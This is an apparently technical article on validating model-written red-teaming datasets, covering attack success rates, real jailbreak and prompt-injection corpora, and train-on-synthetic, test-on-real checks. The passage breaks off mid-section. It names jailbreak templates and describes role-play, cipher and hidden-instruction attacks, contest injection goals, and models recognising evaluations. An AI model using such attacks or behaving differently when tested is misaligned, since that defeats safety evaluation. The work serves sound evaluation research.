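# Validating LLM-generated red-teaming and safety-evaluation datasets: train-on-synthetic, test-on-real and distributional fidelity checks

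## What a synthetic safety dataset is and what it means to validate one

A synthetic safety dataset is a collection of prompts that one language model has written so that developers can test how another handles harmful requests. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a prompt is the text someone sends it. The prompts are called synthetic because a model wrote them, not a person using a system. Validating the dataset means checking that it works for its intended purpose, and the checks differ a good deal from one purpose to another.

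Such datasets are used in red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or ways to misuse it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. To test whether a model will write fake news, an evaluator sends it an attack prompt, which is a request meant to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. The model under test, called the target model, replies with a joke headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and notes that the story is false. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model with written instructions, and these judges can disagree about this reply. A phrase list would count it as a success because it contains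 no refusal, but a person may well decide that the headline could not hurt anyone.

The attack success rate is the share of prompts in an attack set that draw a response the judge marks as unsafe. If the judge marks 10 of 200 responses as unsafe, the rate is 5%. A more lenient judge might mark only 4 of the same 200, which would lower the rate to 2% even though the target model's responses are the same.

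Many attack prompts are adapted from more direct requests. MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, publishes a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get a model past its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the seed prompt, which makes a harmful request directly, from the attack prompt, which makes the same request using a device such as role-play or an encoding. Attack prompts that share a tactic or framing form an attack family.

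### Why evaluators generate prompts

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 published from 2023 on, 21 were written entirely by language models. Very few of the 144 contained natural exchanges between users and models.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, and Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, add that a hand-written set may carry its writers' limited perspectives. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built *Bloom* to write test scenarios from a description of the behaviour to look for, and they give saving researcher time as a main reason. Once such a pipeline is running, producing more prompts takes little extra effort. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one model can write adversarial prompts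 for another in numbers that human red teams cannot match.

Developers' logs contain real attacks, but OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that labs usually cannot share private user conversations with outside researchers. A new kind of risk may also not appear in the logs at all. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) therefore generate prompts from written policies, each describing a whole class of unsafe content. When a new risk appears, they update the policy, whereas a test set built on fixed examples would need many new ones.

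Public test sets also become less useful over time. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Prompts leak into training data, models come to score so well that the set no longer separates them, and the thing being measured can change while the labels stay the same, as when hate speech takes up new targets and vocabulary. Developers can also deliberately train against published prompts, which is one reason Maple and colleagues keep their attack set secret. Fresh prompts that are used only once avoid the leakage, but they help less against a developer who can train on output from the same generator.

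### Real attacks, generated prompts and the sample in hand

Let P be the distribution of real attacks on a target model, meaning the prompts people send to draw unsafe behaviour from it, weighted by frequency. Let Q be the distribution of prompts the generator produces. Let R be the reference sample, a finite set of real prompts that an evaluator compares with the synthetic ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses P and Q in almost the same way, but Kaur's P covers all traffic to a deployed model, including prompts from ordinary users.

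In most work on synthetic data, an evaluator starts with real data. Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 patient records and wants to give researchers data they can use without seeing any real patient's record. It sets 2,000 records aside, fits a generator to the other 8,000, and draws artificial records from it. Hospital staff can then check whether the artificial records have the same averages and correlations as the held-out records, or whether a model trained on the artificial records predicts well on the held-out ones (train on synthetic, test on real, or TSTR). The held-out records are a sound basis for comparison because they come from the same source as the records used to fit the generator.

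An evaluator who generates attack prompts often starts from policy text rather than a dataset of real attacks, so there are no real attacks to hold out. The prompts depend on both the policy and the model that writes them. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own safety training rather than the policy. Filtering also shapes the dataset. Hu and colleagues give an attack model the policy and ask for between 1,000 and 10,000 proposals. They try each proposal on a small stand-in model, sample five responses, and keep the proposal only if a judge marks all five as harmful. Q is then the distribution of the proposals they keep. A high attack success rate on such a set partly reflects the filter, so readers need a description of the filter to interpret the rate.

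Each target model has its own P, which is less stable than the distribution of a hospital's patient data because attackers respond to changes in the model. They keep what works and drop what does not, so a developer who blocks one attack family changes the mix of attacks that arrives the next month.

### Four uses and what each needs from the data

An invented case shows how far the demands differ. Real attackers use two attack families, role-play in 90% of attempts and encoded text in the other 10%. A generator writes equal numbers of both. Two target models fail at different rates on each family:

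| | Role-play | Encoded text | Failure rate under P (90/10) | Failure rate under Q (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

The failure rate is the share of prompts drawn from a stated distribution on which the target model behaves unsafely. If $h(x)$ is the probability that the model behaves unsafely on prompt $x$, then the two right-hand columns are

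$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[h(x)].$$

**Finding failures.** An evaluator who only wants to find cases where Model A handles encoded text badly does not need to reproduce the 90/10 split. The lopsided generator is the better tool, since half its prompts test that weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" because one verified example shows that the failure can happen. The set needs variety more than realism. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) pointed out that a set can cover its categories and still be redundant, because many prompts differ by only a few words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no failures does not show that the risk is low.

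**Comparing models.** In the table, Model A is the safer model under real attack but scores worse on the synthetic set. To rank the models correctly, Q must be reasonably close to P, but it doesn't have to match exactly. Model A ranks as safer as long as encoded prompts make up less than one sixth of the set. If they made up 12%, both models' rates would be slightly off, but the ranking would still be correct.

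The judge has to treat the models alike as well. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Take two models with the same true rate of 5% and a judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses from both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe responses and 10% of the second's, the expected scores are 6.4% and 14%. The gap comes entirely from the judge. And a comparison fails in yet another way if one developer has trained on the prompts and the other has not.

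Estimating a failure rate in deployment depends on the 90/10 split. To report 4.8% for Model A, an evaluator needs either prompts drawn from P, or prompts from Q and the true weights of the families to reweight the results. Reweighting cannot account for a family that the generator never produced. Without any information about P, the evaluator needs a linking assumption, which is a stated reason to think that results on the test prompts carry over to real attacks.

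Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by using real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw a uniform sample of recent conversations and have the unreleased model write the next reply. This gives a failure rate per reply across ordinary use, which differs from a failure rate per attack, so a reader has to know which one a developer means. The size of the test set matters even when its distribution matches that of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model receives far more queries than any test contains. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attacks will probably not show up among 1,000 test prompts, but will occur about 100 times in a million attacks.

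**Training or testing a guard classifier.** A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that a system can block the harmful ones. Its training data needs both kinds, including harmless examples that are hard to tell from harmful ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each risky example with a benign one that has similar wording, so that the classifier cannot rely on alarming words. It also adds other languages because attackers may switch out of English. The training corpus described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has about 1.26 million records, and 48% of them are harmless prompts written to sit close to the edge of a rule. Training data like this does not need to resemble real traffic. Wrong labels do more damage because the classifier learns them, so *BARRED* (2026) has models debate each generated example. In testing, a developer can use borderline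 cases to find the classifier's boundary, but the false alarm rate on them is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will be blocked.

### Three questions that go by the name of validation

*Are the items correctly labelled?* A prompt labelled "harmful" should be one where compliance would break the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues quote a published attack set that lists a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. A model that answers this request has done nothing wrong, but its answer raises the attack success rate. To check labels, someone has to read the prompts against the policy, and careful readers will not always agree. Some of the benchmark developers interviewed by Li and colleagues treat such disagreement as an error to reduce through training and repeated rounds of annotation. Others think it shows that people hold different views of what is safe, and that a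 single label hides those differences.

Evaluators usually check whether synthetic items resemble real ones by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that represents a text. The program that computes embeddings gives similar texts nearby vectors, so an evaluator can measure how close the synthetic prompts are to the real ones. The result depends on what the program counts as similar. Two requests about fake news may have nearby vectors even though one is a plain question and the other an elaborate role-play, and the role-play may be what gets the target model to give a harmful answer.

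Resemblance has two sides, fidelity and diversity. Fidelity is how closely individual synthetic items resemble real ones. Diversity is how much variety the dataset contains, measured alone or against the range of the real data. A generator can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a generator asked for 1,000 requests for fake news may return 900 in which a novelist needs a newspaper clipping for a book. Each would pass for something a person typed, so fidelity is high, but the dataset mostly tests one trick. This is called mode collapse, in which the generator concentrates on a few kinds of output and rarely or never produces others. Hu and colleagues suggest that fidelity matters most to someone who wants realistic rates for a product with live traffic, and diversity to someone who wants data for safety training.

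*Do the items give the same answer as real ones?* This question is about results. An evaluator might ask whether a guard classifier trained on synthetic prompts catches real attacks, or whether five target models rank in the same order on synthetic and real prompts. Realistic prompts don't guarantee either result. In the invented case above, the comparison of Models A and B would come out backwards even if every synthetic prompt matched a real attacker's prompt word for word, because the proportions are wrong. Conversely, stilted prompts that no user would type may still rank models correctly, provided they exploit the same weaknesses as real attacks. Appearance does affect results in one known way. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so a prompt that reads like a test can draw a different response than a real request would.

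An evaluator can check labels using only the policy, but needs R to answer the other two questions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic from which to draw R.

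## Choosing the real prompts to compare against

An evaluator has to build the reference sample R from prompts that people collected for other reasons. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) released a million conversations with a free chatbot, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) released another million from a site where visitors compare models. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) gathered jailbreaks posted online. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) drew on contests with prize money. Developers also have prompts from their own traffic.

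| Source | Who wrote the prompts | When | Target models | Attackers largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | Visitors from about 205,000 internet addresses | April 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Anyone unwilling to have their chats published |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | Visitors from about 210,000 internet addresses | April to August 2023 | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in nearly half the chats | People attacking commercial products |
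| Forum jailbreaks (Shen and colleagues) | 803 user accounts | December 2022 to December 2023 | Mainly ChatGPT | People who keep their methods private |
| Email contest (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | 839 contestants | December 2024 to April 2025 | Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini | People with any other goal |
| Agent contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 contestants | Three weeks, published in 2026 | 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families | People who know little about the system they attack |
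| OpenAI's traffic (Williams and colleagues) | ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-5 series | Business and API users, and people who opt out |

### What the chat logs contain

WildChat's users needed no account, but they had to let the researchers publish their conversations, so an attacker with something serious to hide had good reason to avoid it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that these terms may have drawn people with little money, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Hicke and Tomlinson compared a larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

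The LMSYS site attracted people who wanted to try out models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. The share of attacks varied widely by model. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's moderation tool flags anything the user wrote. By that measure, attempts made up 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. A few users running scripts could account for much of the gap, since the researchers found clusters of near-identical prompts that looked scripted. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who pools conversations from all 25 models gets a mix of prompts that no single model received.

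Many of the attackers in WildChat copied their prompts from the web. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent the jailbreak template Narotica 3,903 times, and that 531 users had sent the "Do Anything Now" template 2,337 times. Evaluators should keep these repeats when estimating a failure rate, because they reflect what people send, but should count each template only once when checking diversity.

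Finding the attacks in a log usually means relying on automatic flags, which miss some of them. In WildChat, the open toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged the same 3.73%. Detoxify therefore caught about 62% of the turns that OpenAI's tool flagged. If it caught the same share of all toxic turns, about 13% of turns would be toxic, whereas at least one of the tools flagged 10.5%. The true figure is probably higher than 13%, because both tools will tend to miss the same subtle cases. Toxic turns are also a poor substitute for attacks in general. Of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so a random sample of them would contain few requests about weapons or malware.

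### Human tactics mined from the logs

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) is an early attempt to extract attack tactics from both logs. The researchers took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's tool had flagged either the prompt or the response. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the about 16,850 prompts whose answers a classifier labeled harmful.

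The researchers read about 200 of these and drew up a list of 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through every prompt, separated the underlying request from the tactics around it, and defined any tactics not on the list. The new tactics included opening with a content warning and hiding the harm in humour. This yielded 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions.

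The two logs had little in common. LMSYS gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, which add up to 6,429. If the grouping is stable, only about 740 clusters appear in both. GPT-4 may have described the same trick in different ways, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is, but neither log seems to come close to covering what people try.

The chat logs, which the researchers present as the richest source of tactics, yielded the most in total but also supplied far more prompts than any other source. Forum jailbreaks were at least as rich per prompt. A set of 666 gave 510 clusters and averaged 6.57 tactics per prompt, compared with 6.26 in the logs. Filtering also affected the result by removing multi-turn attacks, attacks that neither looked toxic nor drew a toxic reply, and attacks that did not work on Tulu2-7B.

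### Newer measurements of misuse

For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public sources, including both logs and two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. They called a conversation a successful jailbreak if software rated both sides toxic, and an unsuccessful one if only the user's side was toxic. Together, the two groups made up about 5% of conversations. On a sample of about 104,000 conversations, they compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats using measures such as vocabulary, readability and compressibility, and found almost no difference. The largest gap was in length. Compared with a user's turn in an ordinary chat, one in a successful jailbreak was 20 percentage points more likely to be longer than to be shorter.

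If real attacks are this plain, a generator that writes elaborate ones is producing the wrong distribution, but the finding that they are plain depends heavily on the labels. Under this definition, a calm request for instructions to make a poison counts as an ordinary chat, and an exchange of insults counts as a successful jailbreak. Shen and colleagues, who relied mostly on the tags people gave their own posts, found that jailbreaks were on average one and a half times as long as other prompts. Creo and colleagues also read a sample of the DEF CON conversations and found that most were not attacks, so an evaluator cannot treat everything from a red-teaming event as adversarial. They add that researchers and other advanced attackers might use more complex attacks than those they observed.

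In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat by subject instead. They found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy, read 450 of them, and judged that 31 (6.9%) asked for help with attacks or exploits. Some of the 31 were framed as respectable, such as one asking for help building a botnet "for educational purposes". Prompts like these are valuable in a reference sample because a toxicity filter would probably miss them.

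The 6.9% is not an estimate of how common attacks are, even among security questions, because Kim and colleagues read 50 prompts from each of nine categories, whatever the category's size. They had also removed conversations flagged as toxic, prompts that opened with known jailbreak phrases, and prompts longer than 7,000 characters, which included many jailbreaks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also excludes conversations tagged as adversarial before drawing 100,000 from WildChat. These exclusions suit the two studies, but an evaluator who uses such a filtered subset as R loses many of the attacks.

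### Distance from ordinary traffic

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured similarity with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, and with embeddings. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

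Some of this gap would appear for any collection on a single subject. Ordinary queries cover so many topics that two picked at random may be no more alike than a query and a benchmark prompt, so it would help to also report how similar the LMSYS queries are to one another. Kaur also found that, on two measures of distance between whole distributions, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the queries, so adding a second benchmark does not make a test set representative of deployment.

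Kaur limits the finding to ordinary traffic. A benchmark could be far from everyday use and still close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing this would require a large public corpus of adversarial traffic. Kaur knows of no such corpus and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. The same caution applies to synthetic attack prompts, because comparing them with a random sample of a chat log mostly shows that attacks differ from homework questions and requests for code.

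### Forums, contests and paid attackers

Forum posts are useful because someone has already identified them as jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found 1,405 among 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. A post shows that somebody thought a prompt worth sharing, but it gives little indication of how often anyone used it. The posters are also a mixed group, since about 79% of the accounts shared a single jailbreak while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

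Larger collections exist, but they may contain fewer human-written prompts than their size suggests. *SoK* (2025) assembles 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Some source labels name an attack method instead of a dataset, so software probably wrote part of the collection. An evaluator can use the labels to pick out the human-written prompts.

Contests produce many human attacks in a short time, but the rules determine what people write. Contestants in the email contest used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. In most rounds, the hidden text had to make an AI assistant send the word "confirmation" to a fixed address. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe earlier games with equally narrow goals, such as making a model print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a secret. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and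 Mixture-of-Models*, argue that a guard classifier can learn to recognise the style of game prompts and still miss real attempts to steal data. They work for Singapore's government technology agency and took 770 harmless test prompts from live chatbots, but they used GPT-4o to generate all 159 of their attacks.

The rules also affect how often each kind of attack appears. In the second phase of the email contest, the organisers blocked paraphrases of attacks from the first. This made the prompts more varied but removed the repetition that is common in real traffic. In the agent contest, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks occur. A few skilled contestants also strongly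 influenced the results.

Most evaluators cannot obtain the best contest data. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen, and none of them worked on a closed model. They gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 4,700 attacks selected from an earlier contest and kept for a private leaderboard.

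Paid red-teamers range from crowd workers to specialists. Zheng and colleagues list 143 people as the users behind Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, all held with one model. In the WildTeaming comparison, prompts from Anthropic's public safety data used an average of only 1.77 tactics. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experts who attacked deployed safeguards for Anthropic's bug bounty or for government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the text with a cipher. People trying to beat strong safeguards have reason to go to that trouble, while others paste a template from a forum in seconds, so a sample of either group would be a poor guide to the other.

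### Developers' private traffic

A developer's own logs come closest to P because they show what people send to the product now, but they can still miss attacks. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, traffic from business customers and the API, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Attackers who want privacy or who automate attacks through the API are likely to be among those excluded. A developer's logs also don't include attacks on models that people download and run on their own computers.

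Successful attacks are also the hardest to find in the logs. If a prompt gets past both the target model's training and the developer's monitoring, the conversation is logged without a flag. An evaluator who builds R from flagged conversations therefore samples only the attacks that a person or a monitoring system detected.

This kind of selection can make the wrong generator look better. Let $s(x)$ be the chance that an attack $x$ ends up in the collection. The collection then follows a distribution proportional to

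$$P(x)\,s(x).$$

Suppose half of real attacks are blunt and half are disguised, and a monitor flags 80% of the blunt ones and 20% of the disguised ones. Blunt attacks will then make up 80% of the flagged sample. Compared against that sample, a generator that writes 80% blunt prompts will appear to match real attacks perfectly, while one that writes half of each, the true mix, will appear wrong. An evaluator who knows the two flagging rates can correct for them by reweighting the sample, except for any kind of attack that the monitor never flags.

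### Preparing the sample

An evaluator should set part of R aside before anyone works on the generator, and use it only for the final comparison. When people copy prompts from one another, a random split puts copies on both sides. A random fifth of WildChat would contain about 780 copies of the Narotica template, with about 3,120 left in the rest. It is safer to keep all copies of a template on the same side, along with all prompts from the same person where the data allow it. WildChat has hashed IP addresses, the email contest has team identifiers, and the game data in *Tensor Trust* (2023) have player identifiers and timestamps.

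Each prompt also needs a date and the name of the model it was aimed at, because attacks become less effective over time. When Shen and colleagues tried their forum jailbreaks on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Yet changing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The tactics still worked after the exact wording had become less effective, so an old collection is a better guide to the tactics people use than to the text they send today. Old collections can also be useful for other purposes. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat still helps predict how often recent models fail in ordinary conversation.

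Newer data are not always better. The larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that the later months contain huge numbers of templated prompts for tasks such as translation, so they limited their main analysis to conversations from before September 2024. However, Williams and colleagues, who used private traffic from a long period, concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better.

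The generator may already have seen R (contamination). A model that has memorised WildChat can reproduce its prompts and score well on resemblance even if it cannot write any attack it hasn't seen. Both big chat logs are public, and Zhao and colleagues recommend WildChat as training data. Outsiders usually cannot check what a closed model was trained on. The best protection is to use unpublished prompts or prompts written after the generator's training cutoff.

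Contamination can also come through the generator's instructions. The WildTeaming generator receives tactics mined from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so its output will resemble those logs by construction. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model sort the successful attacks from their second phase into 12 families, then used the families to guide the writing of 500 new prompts. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that the families help find failures, but comparing the new prompts with the second-phase attacks would be circular. Deleting near-copies from R would not solve this, because the generator can receive a description of a tactic without any of the original wording. The comparison needs a source that was not used to build the generator.

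It is best to use several sources and report the result for each separately. If an evaluator pools the 208,095 unique prompts from the email contest with the 1,405 forum jailbreaks, more than 99% of the sample will be attempts to make an assistant send an email. Separate results can show that a synthetic set resembles forum templates but not the attacks in recent private traffic, so the developer knows what kind of prompt the generator still needs to produce.

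## Training on synthetic prompts and testing on real ones

The most direct use of a reference sample is to test whether a classifier trained on synthetic prompts can recognise real attacks. In this method, called train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR), an evaluator trains a guard classifier on the synthetic prompts and runs it on real prompts that were not used to generate them. The score means little alone, because some collections of real prompts are much easier to classify than others. The evaluator therefore trains a second classifier on other real prompts and runs it on the same test prompts, which is called train on real, test on real (TRTR). If the first classifier does nearly as well as the second, the synthetic prompts can replace real ones as training data, at least for attacks like those in the test.

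### A test designed for hospital data

Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) introduced the name TSTR in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They wanted to generate intensive-care records that hospitals could share without exposing patients, and they needed a way to judge the quality of those records. Most people can spot a bad synthetic photograph, but a synthetic heart-rate trace may look like noise to anyone without medical training.

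The researchers used four vital signs from 17,693 patients, recorded at 15-minute intervals over the first four hours in intensive care. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce similar records. In a GAN, one neural network generates artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. The researchers gave the generator labels taken from real patients, so emergencies were as common in the synthetic records as in the real ones. An evaluator who generates attack prompts usually can't do this, because nobody knows the true proportions.

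The classifiers had to predict seven kinds of trouble in the following hour, such as a fast heart rate or high blood pressure. One learned from real records and the other from synthetic records, and both faced the same held-out patients. Three of the seven tasks show how much the result depends on the measure:

| Event in the next hour | AUROC, trained on real | AUROC, trained on synthetic | AUPRC, trained on real | AUPRC, trained on synthetic | AUPRC, guessing |
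|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Breathing rate above 20 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Blood pressure above 110 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient who has the event higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many of the classifier's alarms are correct as it catches more of the events. For high blood pressure, training on synthetic records gives 91% of the AUROC that training on real records gives, but only 49% of the AUPRC. The gap is so large because the event is rare, and a classifier can rank patients fairly well while still raising many false alarms for each correct one. Attacks are also rare in most traffic, so a developer who plans to run a guard on live prompts should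 check AUPRC or the false alarm rate.

Hyland and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic data (TRTS). On images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, accuracy was 99.1% for TRTR, 97.5% for TSTR and 98.8% for TRTS. They preferred TSTR because TRTS accuracy does not fall when a generator collapses. If a generator produced only one perfect drawing of each digit, a classifier trained on real digits would label all of its output correctly, but a classifier trained on those three drawings would do badly on real handwriting.

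The idea had some precedent. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, count at least four independent inventions of it by GAN researchers. They call the TSTR result the Classification Accuracy Score. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, call TSTR "GAN-train" and TRTS "GAN-test".

### Running the comparison on attack prompts

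The procedure for a guard classifier is as follows.

1. Split the real prompts into a training part and a test part, with all copies of a template on the same side.
2. Generate synthetic prompts without using the test part, and draw as many as there are attacks in the real training part.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on each set, with the same settings and the same harmless prompts.
4. Test both classifiers on the real test part.
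5. Repeat with new random seeds, including fresh draws from the generator.
6. Report both scores with their spread, along with the gap and the ratio between them.

Let $A(D,T)$ be the average score, over the repeated runs, of a classifier trained on $D$ and tested on $T$. If $S$ is the synthetic training set, then

$$\text{TSTR}=A(S,R_{\text{test}}),\qquad \text{TRTR}=A(R_{\text{train}},R_{\text{test}}),$$

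$$\text{gap}=\text{TRTR}-\text{TSTR},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\text{TSTR}}{\text{TRTR}}.$$

The synthetic and real training sets should be the same size because more data usually helps, and synthetic data is easy to produce in bulk. If 100,000 synthetic prompts beat 1,000 real ones, that would not show that the synthetic prompts are as good individually. The unequal comparison is still useful to developers because it is closer to the choice they face, but they should report it separately. Increasing the synthetic set in stages also helps. When Shmelkov and colleagues did this with images of ten kinds of object, accuracy stopped rising at around 15,000 to 20,000 generated images for their best generator and around 5,000 for a weaker one. Images added beyond those points mostly repeated earlier ones.

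Using the same harmless prompts in both sets keeps the classifier from learning a shortcut. If a language model wrote all the attacks in the synthetic set and people wrote all the harmless prompts, the classifier can learn to tell model-written text from human text. It would then do very well on more data of the same kind but miss real attacks, which people wrote. A developer who also wants to test synthetic harmless prompts can substitute them for the shared ones in a separate run.

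Repeated runs matter more for synthetic data than for real data. In the hospital study, the AUPRC for fast breathing varied by about 0.06 with synthetic records and by 0.001 with real ones. An evaluator who generates a single dataset and trains on it once could easily get an unusually high or low score by chance.

Evaluators also must not use the test part to make any decision about the generator. Hyland and colleagues saved 20 versions of their synthetic data during training and chose the version that produced the best-performing classifiers. They used only three of the seven tasks to choose, so results on the other four better indicate how the data would perform on a new task. An evaluator who tries 20 generation prompts and keeps the one with the highest TSTR score needs another set of real attacks for the final result.

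Real attacks are usually scarce, which makes the baseline unreliable too. If an evaluator has only 400 and trains on 300 of them, the TRTR classifier will probably be poor, and a TSTR/TRTR ratio above 1 may only mean that 300 examples were too few to learn from. Testing on the remaining 100 gives a rough estimate at best. Several researchers have looked for measures that predict a TSTR score without training a classifier, but those measures also need real prompts for comparison.

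### What each score misses when a generator collapses

Shmelkov and colleagues damaged a set of real photographs in different ways and treated the results as generated images. When they cut a slightly noisy set of 50,000 images to a random 5,000, TRTS stayed at 95% while TSTR fell from 91% to 80%. When they replaced between 1% and 20% of the pixels in each image with black or white dots, TSTR barely changed, but TRTS fell from 82% to 15%. TRTS therefore depends on the quality of individual items and barely changes when variety is missing, whereas TSTR falls when variety is missing but can stay high even when the items have obvious flaws.

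Both weaknesses matter for attack prompts. The generator that mostly returned a novelist's request for a newspaper clipping could get a high TRTS score, because a guard trained on real attacks may flag nearly all of its prompts. A low TRTS score can be a useful warning that the prompts are mislabeled or look nothing like real attacks, but it can also mean that the generator has found new attacks that were not in the real training data, which is what a red team wants.

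The TSTR score should fall in the novelist case, but it may not fall much, because the guard may learn to recognise the request for fake news itself and catch it in other framings. If the missing attack families are rare in the test data, failing on all of them also has little effect on the average. Ravuri and Vinyals trained image classifiers on the output of BigGAN-deep, then a leading image generator. The classifier's top five guesses included the correct label for 65.9% of real images, compared with 91.5% after training on real photographs. Accuracy was zero on four of the 1,000 classes, including hot-air balloons and spatulas. The overall average didn't show which classes had failed, so an evaluator should also report TSTR for each attack family.

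A synthetic dataset that does badly as a replacement for real data can still be useful as a supplement. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to real ones, the least varied images, which had been by far the worst when used alone, improved results by about 0.2 percentage points. A developer who plans to mix real and synthetic prompts should test that mixture.

### A measured loss on toxic text

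Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, ran a TSTR comparison on detoxification, the task of rewriting an abusive sentence politely while keeping its meaning. Training requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The researchers took the neutral sentences from ParaDetox, an existing dataset of human-produced pairs, and had five language models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito families write new toxic versions. They also had the models write toxic versions of negative film reviews from another dataset, SST-2.

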